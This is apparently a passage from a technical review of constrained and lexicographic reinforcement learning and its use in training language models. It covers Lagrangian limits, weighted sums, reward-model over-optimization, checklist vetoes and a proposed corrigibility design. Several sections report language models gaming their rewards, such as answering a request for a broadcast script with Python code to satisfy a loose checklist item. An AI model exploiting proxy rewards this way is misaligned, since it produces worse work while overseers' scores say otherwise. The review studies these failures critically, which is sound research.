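Subtracting cost from reward gives cost a fixed weight. This met the cost limit on seven of the eight easiest tasks but on only two of the hardest, while the Lagrangian method met it on all of the hardest. A larger weight might have done better, but someone would have had to find it for each task. The Lagrangian method gave up some reward for safety and seldom earned the highest reward. Saute RL's poor results show that its success on the car task does not necessarily carry over to other tasks.

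A method that meets the cost limit at the end of training may have exceeded it earlier. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four of the methods during training on the easiest tasks. When a simulated humanoid had to run without exceeding a speed limit, all four met the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it along the way. The version with a rising penalty exceeded it by more than 100 per cent on average over all of training. PID control reduced these violations relative to the ordinary Lagrangian method on every task where either method had any.

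Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether adapting the multiplier leads to better policies than fixing it at a well-chosen value. They trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers on each task and picked the best one for each limit. On four navigation tasks with limits of 10 and 25, the best fixed multiplier kept the average cost within the limit in four of eight cases. The ordinary adaptive multiplier did so in five and the PID version in four. Some failures were tiny, such as a cost of 25.4 against a limit of 25, but in one case the PID version had a cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10. Adapting the multiplier therefore mainly saves designers a long search for a good value, and doesn't reliably produce a better policy than the best fixed multiplier.

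Limits on industrial problems are harder to meet. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight algorithms on problems such as running power stations, managing stocks and scheduling chemical plants. The best algorithm met the cost limit in five environments, and two algorithms met it in only one. Many of these problems involve on-off decisions, so a small change in the policy can suddenly make a plan infeasible. A conventional optimization solver, given a full mathematical description of the deterministic problems, found the best solution and obeyed every constraint. Such a solver rules out any plan that breaks a constraint, whereas a learning program has to discover by trial and error which policies meet its limits.

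All these tests used average cost. Tetteh and Fleming looked at the worst tenth of episodes for five standard methods on three navigation tasks, again with a cost limit of 25. Across the nine combinations of method and task they tested, the average cost of the worst tenth ranged from 110 to 455. Eight of the nine also exceeded the limit on overall average cost. CPO met it on one task, with an average cost of 19, but earned a reward of only 2.9, while three other methods earned about 25 on the same task. The researchers removed the random variation from the policies' actions for these tests, which may have affected the costs.

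They then tried stricter approaches on tasks with many hazards, including multipliers that respond to the worst episodes and a version of Saute RL. Rewards fell almost to zero, yet the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. But on simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst tenth within the limit and kept the reward high. One was an ordinary Lagrangian method with its target for average cost set below the real limit.

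Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the result depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A runner can usually slow down a little and still cover a good distance, but a robot surrounded by hazards may have no safe route to its goal. If no good policy exists within the limit, changing how the program handles the limit can't create one.

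## Can a learning system follow strict priorities?

Designers often don't know in advance what level of safety is achievable, which makes it hard to set a safety limit. With a strict priority, they don't have to set one. They tell the program to be as safe as possible and to collect reward only in ways that leave safety unchanged. This lexicographic order over policies is harder to learn than a single reward, because the program has only estimates with which to judge whether two actions are equally safe.

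### Filtering actions one objective at a time

Many learning programs estimate an action value for each action in each situation. This is the total reward to expect from taking the action now and the best actions afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method, improves the estimates with the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. A program can use the equation to work out a long plan one step at a time, because the best way to continue from s′ does not depend on how the program got there.

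Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this method to ordered objectives. Their example is Leibniz's ass, which stands between two plates of food and risks losing one to a thief while it eats from the other. Its first objective is to eat enough to survive, and its second is to lose as few plates as possible. Their method, now called thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, estimates separate action values for each objective and caps them at a threshold, so all values above it count as equal. The program keeps the actions with the highest capped value on the first objective, then filters those by the second, and so on to the last objective, which needs no cap.

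A two-year version of the planner's problem shows how this filtering can miss the best policy. Suppose the river needs 40 units in total over the two years, and once that need is met, only the town's water matters. In year 1, a generous release gives the river 30 units and the town 20, while a thrifty one gives the river nothing and the town 40. In year 2, a small release gives the river 10 units and the town 50, while a large one gives the river 40 and the town 10.

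| Year 1 | Year 2 | Total for the river | Total for the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Small | 40 | 70 |
| Generous | Large | 70 | 30 |
| Thrifty | Small | 10 | 90 |
| Thrifty | Large | 40 | 50 |

The best policy is a large release in year 1 and a small one in year 2. But in year 2 the program compares 10 units for the river with 40, and the filter keeps only the large release. Given a large release in year 2, both choices in year 1 reach the cap of 40, so the program picks the small release, which gives the town more. The town ends up with 50 units instead of 70.

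The right choice in year 2 depends on what happened in year 1, but the program has only one set of values for year 2. The Bellman equation works for ordinary rewards because a total can be split into past and future reward, which isn't true of a capped total. In a 2004 revision of their paper, Gábor and colleagues acknowledged that their recursion gives only a lower bound on the true capped value and may lose optimal solutions.

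The cap causes this problem, not the priority order. Gábor and colleagues show that the Bellman equation still holds, one objective at a time, when the order is strict and has no thresholds. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) likewise finds that optimal policies under a strict order keep many convenient properties of ordinary optimal policies that are lost in constrained problems.

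### Failing to reach the goal

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports a more serious failure in simple mazes. The first priority was to reach a goal, which gave a reward only on arrival, and the second was to avoid bad tiles. Without discounting, every action that leaves the goal reachable has the same value on the first objective and passes the filter, so the program can wander among safe tiles forever. With discounting and a threshold equal to the full reward, only the final step into the goal meets the threshold, so the program takes the shortest route and ignores the bad tiles.

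In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) warned that policies learned with values capped at a threshold can be arbitrarily bad, even when another policy meets that threshold. For their simulated car, they replaced the fixed threshold with slack, so an action passes if its value is within a set amount of the best action's value.

Tercan and Prabhu show that slack doesn't solve the maze problem either. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and γ is 0.9. Avoiding the bad tiles takes two extra steps, which lowers the value of the first move from 90 to 73, so the slack must be at least about 17. But when the program is next to the goal, waiting one step lowers the value from 100 to 90, so the slack must be below 10 or the program may wait forever. The two requirements are compatible only if γ is below about 0.62, and designers usually set it close to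 1.

### How much slack is safe?

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) uses slack only to deal with errors in the estimates. Two equally safe actions almost never have exactly equal estimated values during learning, so without slack, random errors would decide between them and the lower-priority objectives would have no influence.

One value-based algorithm filters actions one objective at a time, keeping those whose value is within a set slack of the best. It provably converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in a finite problem with bounded rewards, provided that it keeps trying every action in every situation and the slack is small enough. The slack must be positive but smaller than the smallest gap between two unequal action values, and that gap is usually unknown in advance.

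With a larger slack τ, the eventual loss on each of the top two objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, a slack of 0.1 can therefore lead to a loss of up to 10, because the program can lose up to 0.1 at every step. The third objective has no such guarantee. Slack may allow an action that is slightly worse on the first objective, attractive on the second and disastrous on the third.

The other algorithms in the paper are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. They improve the first objective, then improve the second while Lagrange multipliers keep the first from falling by more than a small tolerance, and continue this way through the remaining objectives. If the underlying learning method finds a local or global optimum for a single reward, the lexicographic version does the same for the whole ordered set of objectives, up to an error that depends on how well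 the neural networks can represent policies and values.

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods on three simulated tasks. One task was a grid with unsafe squares, where random pushes moved the robot a tenth of the time. The value-based algorithm was the safest there but earned no reward. The two policy-gradient versions were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward than either. In the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the value-based algorithm earned the most reward among the safer policies.

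At a busy road junction, the car crashed about as often under every method as a car that acted at random, though with several methods it learned to reach its destination more often. The researchers call this failing gracefully, because the program pursues the second objective when the first is too difficult. This is a doubtful advantage in a car, since a designer who gave priority to avoiding collisions would probably prefer one that stayed out of the junction.

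### Improving one objective without harming those above it

Tercan and Prabhu use gradients instead of the Bellman equation. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises that objective fastest. Their algorithm starts with the gradient of the most important objective that is still below its threshold. If moving in that direction would lower a more important objective, the algorithm turns the direction until it is less than 90 degrees from that objective's gradient, by a margin the designer chooses. Without this margin, a step at exactly 90 degrees can still lower an objective that curves downwards. If no suitable direction exists, the algorithm stops.

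Four of ten training runs found policies that succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes on a kind of maze that Q-learning fails to solve. Seven of ten did so on a maze where avoiding bad tiles was the top priority. The algorithm can solve both kinds of problem, but not reliably.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *LPPG-RL* that this algorithm and the policy-gradient method of Skalse and colleagues both need thresholds tuned to the scale of the rewards. At each step, their method picks a random objective from the priority list and improves it without lowering those above it. If no update can do this, the method moves up one level and tries again. In simulated navigation tasks, it performed better and more stably than both earlier methods.

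They also prove that their method converges to at least a local optimum, but only for steps below a certain size. That size shrinks to zero when the direction of change is at right angles to a more important objective's gradient. Their method often produces such directions when objectives conflict, so the theorem gives the least assurance in the cases where priorities matter most.

A program can also solve a thresholded order as a series of constrained problems. It starts with the most important threshold and adds the others one at a time until it can no longer meet them all. Tercan and Prabhu point out that it is very hard to tell whether a set of thresholds is impossible to meet or just slow to learn.

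### When is a large weight enough?

A designer could avoid these special algorithms by using a weighted sum with a very large weight on the top objective. Suppose the total contribution of the lower objectives ranges from 0 to R, and any two options that differ on the top objective differ by at least d. A top weight K greater than R/d then reproduces the priority order, because an advantage of d on the top objective adds Kd to the score, which is more than R, the most the lower objectives can offset. The planner's score of 101r + w, for whole units, meets this condition with R = 100 and d = 1.

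The condition can expose mistakes in a reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, using five primary yes-or-no criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. Here R is 4 and d is 1, so a weight of 5 on each primary criterion would ensure that an idea meeting more primary criteria always scores higher. The paper instead uses what it calls a lexicographic reward, which counts only the primary criteria if an idea meets at least four of them, and all nine criteria otherwise. An idea that meets all five primary criteria earns 5 points, but one that meets only three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7. Strong optimization of this reward would therefore favour ideas that fail two primary criteria.

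Most learning programs maximize expected reward, so small differences in probability can make d very small. Suppose a disaster subtracts 1 point, and one policy's probability of causing it is 0.000001 lower than another's. Then d is at most a millionth, and the top weight must be more than a million times R. A large enough weight always exists in a finite problem, because some optimal policy is at one of finitely many corners. But finding that weight requires detailed knowledge of the environment.

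Shakerinava and colleagues describe a preference that no single reward can represent. Under this preference, any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. If that chance can be arbitrarily small, any finite weight on safety is too low for some choice.

The same thing happens on the planner's quarter circle, w² + r² = 100², even without chance. Maximizing Kr + w gives the town 100/√(1 + K²) units. With K = 100, the town gets 1 unit and river health falls by only 0.005. Strictly prioritizing the river would leave the town with nothing, so many people would prefer the weighted sum, even though it departs slightly from strict priority.

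A weight can also become too small when R grows. If the process continues indefinitely and each step can yield up to b units of lower-priority reward, the discounted total can reach b/(1 − γ), which is 100b when γ is 0.99. Without discounting, the total has no upper limit. R also grows with the optimizer's skill. Like the exact penalty, the score 101r + w stops protecting the river on the straight frontier once t exceeds 101.

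A pass-or-fail threshold can keep d from shrinking. In an example from Tercan and Prabhu, a driver wants the most enjoyable trip within a budget for tolls. The program tracks the unspent budget, as in Saute RL, and this also solves the problem in the planner's two-year example. The penalty for exceeding the budget is larger than all the enjoyment a trip could offer, so every trip within the budget scores higher than every trip over it. But if the tolls are uncertain, a one-in-a-thousand risk of overspending lowers a trip's expected score by only a thousandth of the penalty, and enough extra enjoyment can offset that.

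### Weight gaps in a design for corrigible AI

A corrigible AI system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes to build such a system from five objectives. In order of priority, they are waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing the task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with large gaps between some of the weights, α1 to α5. For example, the weights for side effects and the task must satisfy

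α4 > (2B/|c_min|) α5.

The task reward lies between −B and B, so the width of its range, 2B, corresponds to R. |c_min| corresponds to d and must be the smallest penalty for a side effect. Under this and two similar conditions, Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game is always to wait for approval, tell the truth and avoid side effects.

The proof depends on a lower limit for the side-effect penalty. The penalty is the average change in several of the assistant's expectations, such as whether the off switch will work, and these can change by arbitrarily small amounts. If B is 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.001, avoiding side effects must have more than 2,000 times the weight of the task.

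The extension to many rounds has a stricter requirement, that each safety margin exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. The margin for side effects is at most α4, but the sum is more than 4α4, because the three weights ranked above α4 are all larger. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/4, which means γ must be below 1/9. At that discount factor, reward two steps ahead counts for little more than 1 per cent of its full value, so the guarantee covers only extremely short-sighted assistants. Enlarging the gaps as γ approaches 1, as Nayebi suggests, can't remove this limit, because larger weights raise both sides of the condition.

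### What is left for the lower objectives?

Lower-priority objectives influence many choices when exact ties on the higher ones are common. Gábor and colleagues trained a program to play noughts and crosses with winning or drawing as the first priority and finishing quickly as the second. Many moves lead to the same result, so the program could often choose one that ended the game sooner. Against opponents that played at least partly at random, its wins took about 3.3 moves on average, compared with 4.2 for a program that learned only to win.

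When no options tie on the higher objectives, the lower ones can be improved only as far as the slack allows. In the grid with random pushes, every route to the goal may carry slightly more risk than staying away, which could explain why the safest program earned nothing. The next table shows how much water the planner can give the town if the river comes first but may fall below its best achievable level by a set amount.

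| Slack in river health | Straight frontier | Bends outward | Bends inward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 5 | 31 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 1.1 |

On the outward curve, insisting on the last unit of river health deprives the town of 14 units of water. On the inward curve, giving up even 20 units of river health gives the town almost no extra water.

When 100 units are available, a slack of 20 has the same effect as a floor of 80 for the river. In a drought that leaves only 30 units, no plan can meet the floor, but plans can still stay within the slack. On the straight frontier, the town gets 20 units and the river keeps 10, so an allowance that seemed modest in a normal year takes two thirds of the river's water.

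## What happens when language models are trained with sums, limits or vetoes?

Developers train language models with some of the algorithms used to train simulated robots, but they have no simulator to score an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they build the reward from human judgements in three steps.

1. They fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model.
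2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points to 88 per cent.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn high scores. It usually subtracts a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the reference model.

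Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use best-of-n sampling, in which the model generates n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score.

When a rater prefers a detailed but slightly dangerous answer, the reward model learns that trade-off even though nobody has stated a weight. Developers can control the trade-off by training a separate score for each attribute and combining the scores, for example as helpfulness − ν × harm − μ × length, where ν and μ are weights. This is a weighted sum in an open policy space, because the policies are all the ways the model could answer.

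### Over-optimizing a learned score

Optimization can go wrong even with a single learned score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in an artificial setting, because enough human labels would have cost too much. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

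The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score follows d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, compared with about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the fall in the gold score. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

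*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) includes the amount of preference data in the scaling law. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, its formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain why the gold score falls when the search is strong. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then still raises the gold score on average, though by less than the proxy score rises.

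One likely cause is that the model starts to produce answers unlike those the reward model learned from. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated out answers containing words or word fragments that did not fit the patterns in the reward model's training data. The proxy and the gold model agreed on which of two answers was better 76 per cent of the time for familiar answers and 58 per cent for unfamiliar ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The share of unfamiliar answers grew during training. The planner's weights failed in a similar way when the optimizer applied them far from the levels stakeholders had considered. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "optimization amplification" for strong search turning small flaws in a proxy into systematic exploitation.

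The minimum rule offers some protection against such errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then optimized either the average or the lowest of the five scores. Suppose four models give an answer 3 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 9. The average, 4.2, ranks this answer above one that all five models score at 4, while the lowest score, 3, ranks it below. When a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, best-of-n sampling over-optimized the average but not the lowest score. With reinforcement learning, avoiding over-optimization of the lowest score also required a small KL penalty.

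All five models in that experiment estimate the same quantity, so taking the lowest score guards against a measurement error in one of them. It doesn't prevent a trade-off between helpfulness and harm that all five have learned, and it fails if all five overrate the same unfamiliar answers.

Correcting for a known bias may not be enough either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding a correction for length changed the balance between KL divergence and answer quality, but did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse. The correction penalized one known way of earning an undeserved score but left the others available.

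### Limits instead of fixed weights

When several reward models are added together, someone has to choose the weights, and each component can be over-optimized separately. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, address both problems by setting a threshold for each component, beyond which its score is no longer a useful guide to quality. Lagrange multipliers serve as weights that change during training to keep each component within its useful range. Moskovitz and colleagues also give a method for finding the thresholds in a single training run.

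Such a threshold is a ceiling, unlike the planner's floor for the river, and it limits how far the optimizer relies on a score. It still reduces compensation, because extra points on a component that has reached the threshold can no longer offset losses elsewhere.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit on harm. Raters rank the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. A positive cost is meant to indicate a harmful answer. Training maximizes average reward while adjusting a Lagrange multiplier, λ, to keep average cost within a limit.

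The researchers applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent, and people also rated the final model more helpful. These gains do not show that a limit works better than a weight, because the rounds also added new data, as well as prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

A narrower comparison used seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness for helpfulness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but improved the model less than the adaptive multiplier did. This comparison better isolates the effect of how the weight is set, but an untested fixed weight between these values might have done as well as the adaptive multiplier.

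The KL penalty makes a suitable fixed weight possible in principle. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often. One is harmful, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the other is a refusal, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. If the cost has weight λ and the KL penalty has weight β, the best policy gives the harmful answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(2 − 2λ)/β)).

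| KL penalty β | Harmful answers at λ = 0.9 | At λ = 1 | At λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 50% | 0% |

With a strong KL penalty, the share of harmful answers changes gradually with the weight, like the planner's choice on the frontier that bends outward. As the penalty weakens and optimization strengthens, the change becomes more abrupt, approaching the sudden jump on the straight frontier. An error of a tenth in a fixed weight is then enough to make every answer harmful or every answer a refusal.

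Raters also agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69 and 67 per cent, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (62 per cent). A model trained on the single preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Because both the labels and the training method differed, this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

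### What does the average cover?

In the two-answer example, a limit of zero on average cost allows half the answers to be harmful. It would also allow nine in ten to be harmful if each of those had a cost of 1 and the tenth had a cost of −9, because the average would still be zero. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to meet the limit, then applied it to the average instead because they could not guarantee the stricter version with reinforcement learning. They add a constant to the average cost to make the limit stricter, but a very safe answer can still offset a harmful one.

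Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) criticize this guarantee in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* because multiplier methods may meet a limit only on average over training rounds, and because a limit on expected cost also averages over answers.

Their method, CS-RLHF, replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty of λ for each unit by which average cost exceeds the limit, like the penalty on the planner's shortfalls below the floor. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the penalty for an excess of more than R/λ is larger than any possible gain in reward. To keep the excess within 0.01 when rewards go up to 10, λ must be at least 1,000. The paper's guarantee is of this kind, but the researchers use a moderate λ in practice, and their algorithm does not use R. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best solution.

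The fixed penalty avoids the need to average over training rounds, but it still applies to the average cost over answers. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a limit on every answer would make training focus on the worst violation and become brittle. Their own objection to averages therefore still partly applies to their method.

They also train their cost model only on safe-or-unsafe labels, not on comparisons between answers. Six answers to one prompt yield 15 comparisons but only six labels, so the comparisons can dominate when a model learns from both. Ranking two harmless answers then pushes one towards a higher cost, and it may end up on the unsafe side. In one of their examples, Safe RLHF's cost model gave a safe answer about a character picking a lock a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while theirs gave it 0.05.

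Human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF to existing methods in about 60 per cent of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. CS-RLHF uses both the new cost model and the fixed penalty, so we can't tell from this result whether the penalty was responsible. The lock-picking example suggests that a better measure of harm may matter as much as the rule that limits it.

Two other methods change what the limit covers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method called HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. A 2026 method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, because an average can hide rare but severe failures. In the simplest kind of distributional limit, the share of answers above any given cost must not exceed the share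 above that cost in a chosen reference distribution, so a very safe answer can't offset a very harmful one.

The confidence requirement is there because a developer who tests a model on a small sample may find a low average cost by luck.

### Does the final model meet the limits?

Developers normally release the last model from a training run, not an average of all the models along the way. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show with a simple example why the usual updates may never settle. Suppose each step changes x by αy to increase the product xy, and changes y by −αx to decrease it, where α is the step size. The solution is x = y = 0, but every step multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the pair is about 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps. A language model and its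 multiplier can cycle too, as the planner's plan and multiplier did.

Their method predicts the next change in both the policy and the multipliers and uses the prediction to correct the current step. They prove that if the algorithm can choose any distribution over answers, the last policy converges to the best one that meets all the limits. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of that solution, whose size depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. Both results assume that rewards are bounded, some policy meets every limit with some margin, and the reference model gives every allowed answer a positive probability.

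The theorem covers objectives that combine a weighted sum with several limits. Developers can weight attributes such as conciseness and helpfulness, and set minimum average scores for others, such as factual accuracy. Convergence makes the final model predictable, but individual answers can still be unsafe because the minimums apply only to averages.

### Setting the price when the model answers

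A developer can also apply a limit without retraining the language model. Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, generates several answers to each of a small set of calibration prompts and scores them for reward r and cost c. It uses these scores to estimate the weight λ on cost at which expected cost just meets the limit. A simple search is enough, because raising λ never raises expected cost under the optimal policy. When a user asks a question, LARA generates several answers and returns the one with the highest r − λc.

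The researchers tested it on language models with about 3 billion parameters. For the Llama model, the calibrated λ was 0.6. The model exceeded the limit on average cost at lower values, while at higher values it met the limit but gave up more helpfulness than necessary. The comparison uses the same model and scores throughout, so it isolates the effect of the weight. It also shows that a fixed weight can keep a model within a limit if someone estimates the weight for the actual distribution of prompts and answers. The estimate may be wrong if users' questions differ from those in the calibration set.

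On 1,024 test prompts, LARA with best-of-n sampling gave the best balance among the methods that leave the language model unchanged. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better. But the benefit of the calibrated weight depended on the scorer. When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, setting λ to 0, 0.6 or 2 made little difference to best-of-n sampling.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the evaluator. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models in the main evaluation, so it may have merged the two attributes into one impression of quality. That explanation is plausible, but those reward and cost models came from the Safe RLHF project and may reward some of the same features as the scores that LARA used. Human ratings of the two attributes would be a better test.

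LARA's guarantee also applies only to choices between complete answers. When a program uses the combined score to choose each word or word fragment, the same λ is only a rule of thumb, because the score of an unfinished answer depends on everything that might follow.

### Checklists with vetoes

Some developers replace the reward model with a rubric, a checklist written for each prompt. Another language model checks each item, and the reward is the share of items that the answer satisfies. This makes the objective easier to inspect, but it is still a sum. An answer that fails one of ten items because it cheats scores 0.9, while an honest answer that satisfies eight scores 0.8.

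*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds veto items to the checklist during training. For each prompt, a program compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that a stronger model wrote in advance. If the highest-scoring answer exploits a loophole in an item, the program either rewrites that item or adds a veto item that forbids the exploit. An answer that violates a veto item gets a reward of zero, whatever it scores on the other items. *CARE* notes that earlier methods, including one by Huang and colleagues (2025), also used such vetoes successfully.

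In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the checklist required only that the answer be "a script", and the model returned Python code. The program then added an item requiring a script for a broadcast or announcement. In another case, the checklist for an Arabic prompt covered the content but not the language, and the model mixed Arabic with Chinese characters.

When no loophole appears, the program looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and adds or sharpens an ordinary item. The researchers tested the parts separately on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small language model. In the table, higher scores are better, and only the second and third rows differ in how the forbidding items are enforced.

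| Training method | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original checklist, averaged | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Loophole repairs, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Loophole repairs, with vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Loophole repairs with vetoes, but no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |
| Sharper quality items only | 9.3 | 81.1 | 2.98 |
| Full CARE method | 10.7 | 83.9 | 3.15 |

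Vetoes beat averaging on all three tests, although the differences on InfoBench and FollowBench are modest. Of these studies, this one compares a sum with a veto most directly. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the checklist items change in response to the model's answers, so the two runs may have ended up with different checklists. Most of the gain on Arena-Hard came from sharper quality items rather than vetoes.

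The full method was also the only one that kept improving the model's answers relative to the stronger model's throughout 300 training steps. With the original checklist, the answers improved until about step 100 and then got worse, the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models. Adding two general items against cheating delayed the decline until about step 220. A list of vetoes fixed in advance may therefore also become less effective as the model finds loopholes nobody anticipated.

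The row without reference answers shows how much the results depend on adding the right vetoes. Human reviewers agreed with 99 per cent of the program's decisions about loopholes when there was a reference answer, but only 67 per cent when there wasn't. Training with the less reliable vetoes gave worse results than the original checklist on InfoBench and FollowBench. A wrong veto takes away the whole reward, rather than the fraction lost to a wrong item in an average.

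A large enough weight on an item would also rank every answer that satisfies it above every answer that doesn't. Unlike the veto, it would still rank the failing answers against each other. That can matter during learning, because the algorithm used for CARE compares several answers to the same prompt. If all of them violate a veto, they all get zero, and the comparison doesn't show which one came closest.

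### A limit inside the reward and a limit on the choice

Adding a limit to the reward doesn't always have an effect. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) scored each step of a model's reasoning on seven attributes, including logical validity, factual support and the amount of new information. If a step scored at least 0.5 on both logical validity and factual support, its reward was a weighted average of all seven scores. Otherwise, the reward was the lower of those two scores. Training with this reward produced no detectable improvement in accuracy over ordinary training.

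Part of this failure comes from the formula, which can reward a failing step more than a passing one. A step that scores 0.49 on both logic and factual support fails the threshold and receives 0.49. A step that scores 0.5 on both passes, but it receives only 0.2 if its other five scores are zero.

The programme also averaged the step scores and added the average to other terms, including one for the final answer with a weight of 3. In a ten-step answer, one unsupported step therefore lowers the total by at most 0.1. The limit applied within each step, so good steps and a good final answer could easily make up for a bad step, whereas CARE's veto removes the reward for the whole answer. The negative result is evidence against putting a limit inside a larger sum, but much weaker evidence against vetoes in training. It also comes from one random seed, so a small benefit could have gone undetected.

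Zhang and colleagues then applied the limit after training, when the program selected an answer. They generated several candidate answers and asked another language model, the judge, to choose one. For questions about documents, they gave evidence strict priority over the judge's score. The program kept the most common answer if it appeared word for word in the evidence. If it did not, the program could use the judge's choice, provided that it appeared there. If neither appeared, the program could use a newly derived answer that did.

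| Selection method | Arithmetic, 500 questions | Documents, 300 questions | Documents, 30 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Most common answer | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge's choice | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Rule with the limit | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

On the 30 new questions, giving the judge full control produced the worst results, and the restricted rule produced the best. The researchers had fixed the rule before this test. It kept the most common answer on 22 questions, accepted the judge's choice on four and used a newly derived answer on four. It never replaced a correct common answer with a wrong one. But the sample is tiny, and the rule got only two more questions right than the most common answer did.

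Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to limiting the judge's authority, because every method starts with the same candidate answers. But the rule can also add a new answer, which the other methods can't. On the arithmetic questions, the rule doesn't use the judge's preference. It returns a newly derived and checked answer if one is available, and the most common answer otherwise. The gain there is evidence for checking the arithmetic, but offers little evidence about how to limit a judge. The document questions are a better test, but even those results combine the effect of the limit with the benefit of new answers.

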